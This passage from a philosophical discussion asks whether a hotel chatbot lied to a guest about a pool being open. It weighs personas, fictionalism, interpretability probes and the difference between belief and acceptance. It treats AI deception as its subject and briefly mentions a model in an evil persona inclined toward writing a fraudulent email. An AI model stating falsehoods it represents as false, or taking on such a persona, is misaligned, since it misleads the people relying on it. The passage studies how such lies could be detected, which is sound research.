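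An interpretationist has a reason to count each persona as a separate mind, because each has fairly consistent beliefs and values, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But people can change character too. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but we usually say that he survived as a changed man. The new persona also has access to everything stored under the old one. If the chatbot says the pool is closed, changes persona and then says the pool is open, someone who counts one mind per conversation will say that it changed its mind or lied, while someone who counts personas can say that a second mind disagreed with the first.

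Personas might also be fictional. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant that users talk to as roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that we needn't attribute the character's mental states to the model. On this view, the chatbot lied to Ana only in the sense that Wickham lies to Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen did not lie by writing his words. The comparison is imperfect because Austen's readers know they are reading a novel, while Ana wanted to know about a real pool.

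### Can we read the belief directly?

Chalmers has also called for *propositional interpretability*, working out what an AI system believes and wants from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. This could avoid the difficulties with goals and talk. If a probe showed that the chatbot represented the pool as closed while telling Ana that it was open, we would apparently have caught it lying, whatever it wanted.

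Friedman and Duede argue that we can't tell from a language model's internal states whether it has beliefs until we have studied how it behaves in many different settings. One problem is that a probe finds whatever best matches the researchers' labels, so a probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what experts generally believe, since the two mostly coincide. In the Othello research, the results depended on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

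Their main worry concerns Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it. People accept something when they treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not they believe it. Ana may pack as if rain were certain even though she doubts it will rain. Both states guide action and have to be fairly coherent, so an internal state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. We have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately to tell belief from acceptance. If the chatbot only accepts things for the purposes of each conversation and never believes anything, none of its false statements are lies.

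Weatherson would object to this test because he thinks belief depends on the stakes, so a state that disappears when the stakes are high may still have been a belief rather than mere acceptance. Beckmann and Butlin report another complication. In two recent studies, the internal patterns that tracked what a model liked and what it took to be true both depended on its current persona. When the model was acting as the assistant, one pattern was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a fraudulent email. When the model had taken on an evil persona, the same pattern was strongly active for the email. A researcher reading such a pattern therefore needs to know which persona is present, and would normally find that out from the model's behaviour.

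Cappelen and Dever go further than Friedman and Duede, arguing that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering its mental states. Friedman and Duede still think such findings are useful, and give the example of some fish that find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, then learned from watching them hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a mechanism for filtering them. They needed to observe behaviour to know what to look for, but behaviour alone wouldn't have shown them the mechanism.

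The same combination could help with the hotel's chatbot. Suppose researchers find a state that occurs in many conversations when the chatbot's instructions include a closure, and that switching it off makes the chatbot stop warning guests and stop cancelling their swimming lessons. If this state was active when the chatbot answered Ana, the chatbot probably hadn't overlooked the repairs.
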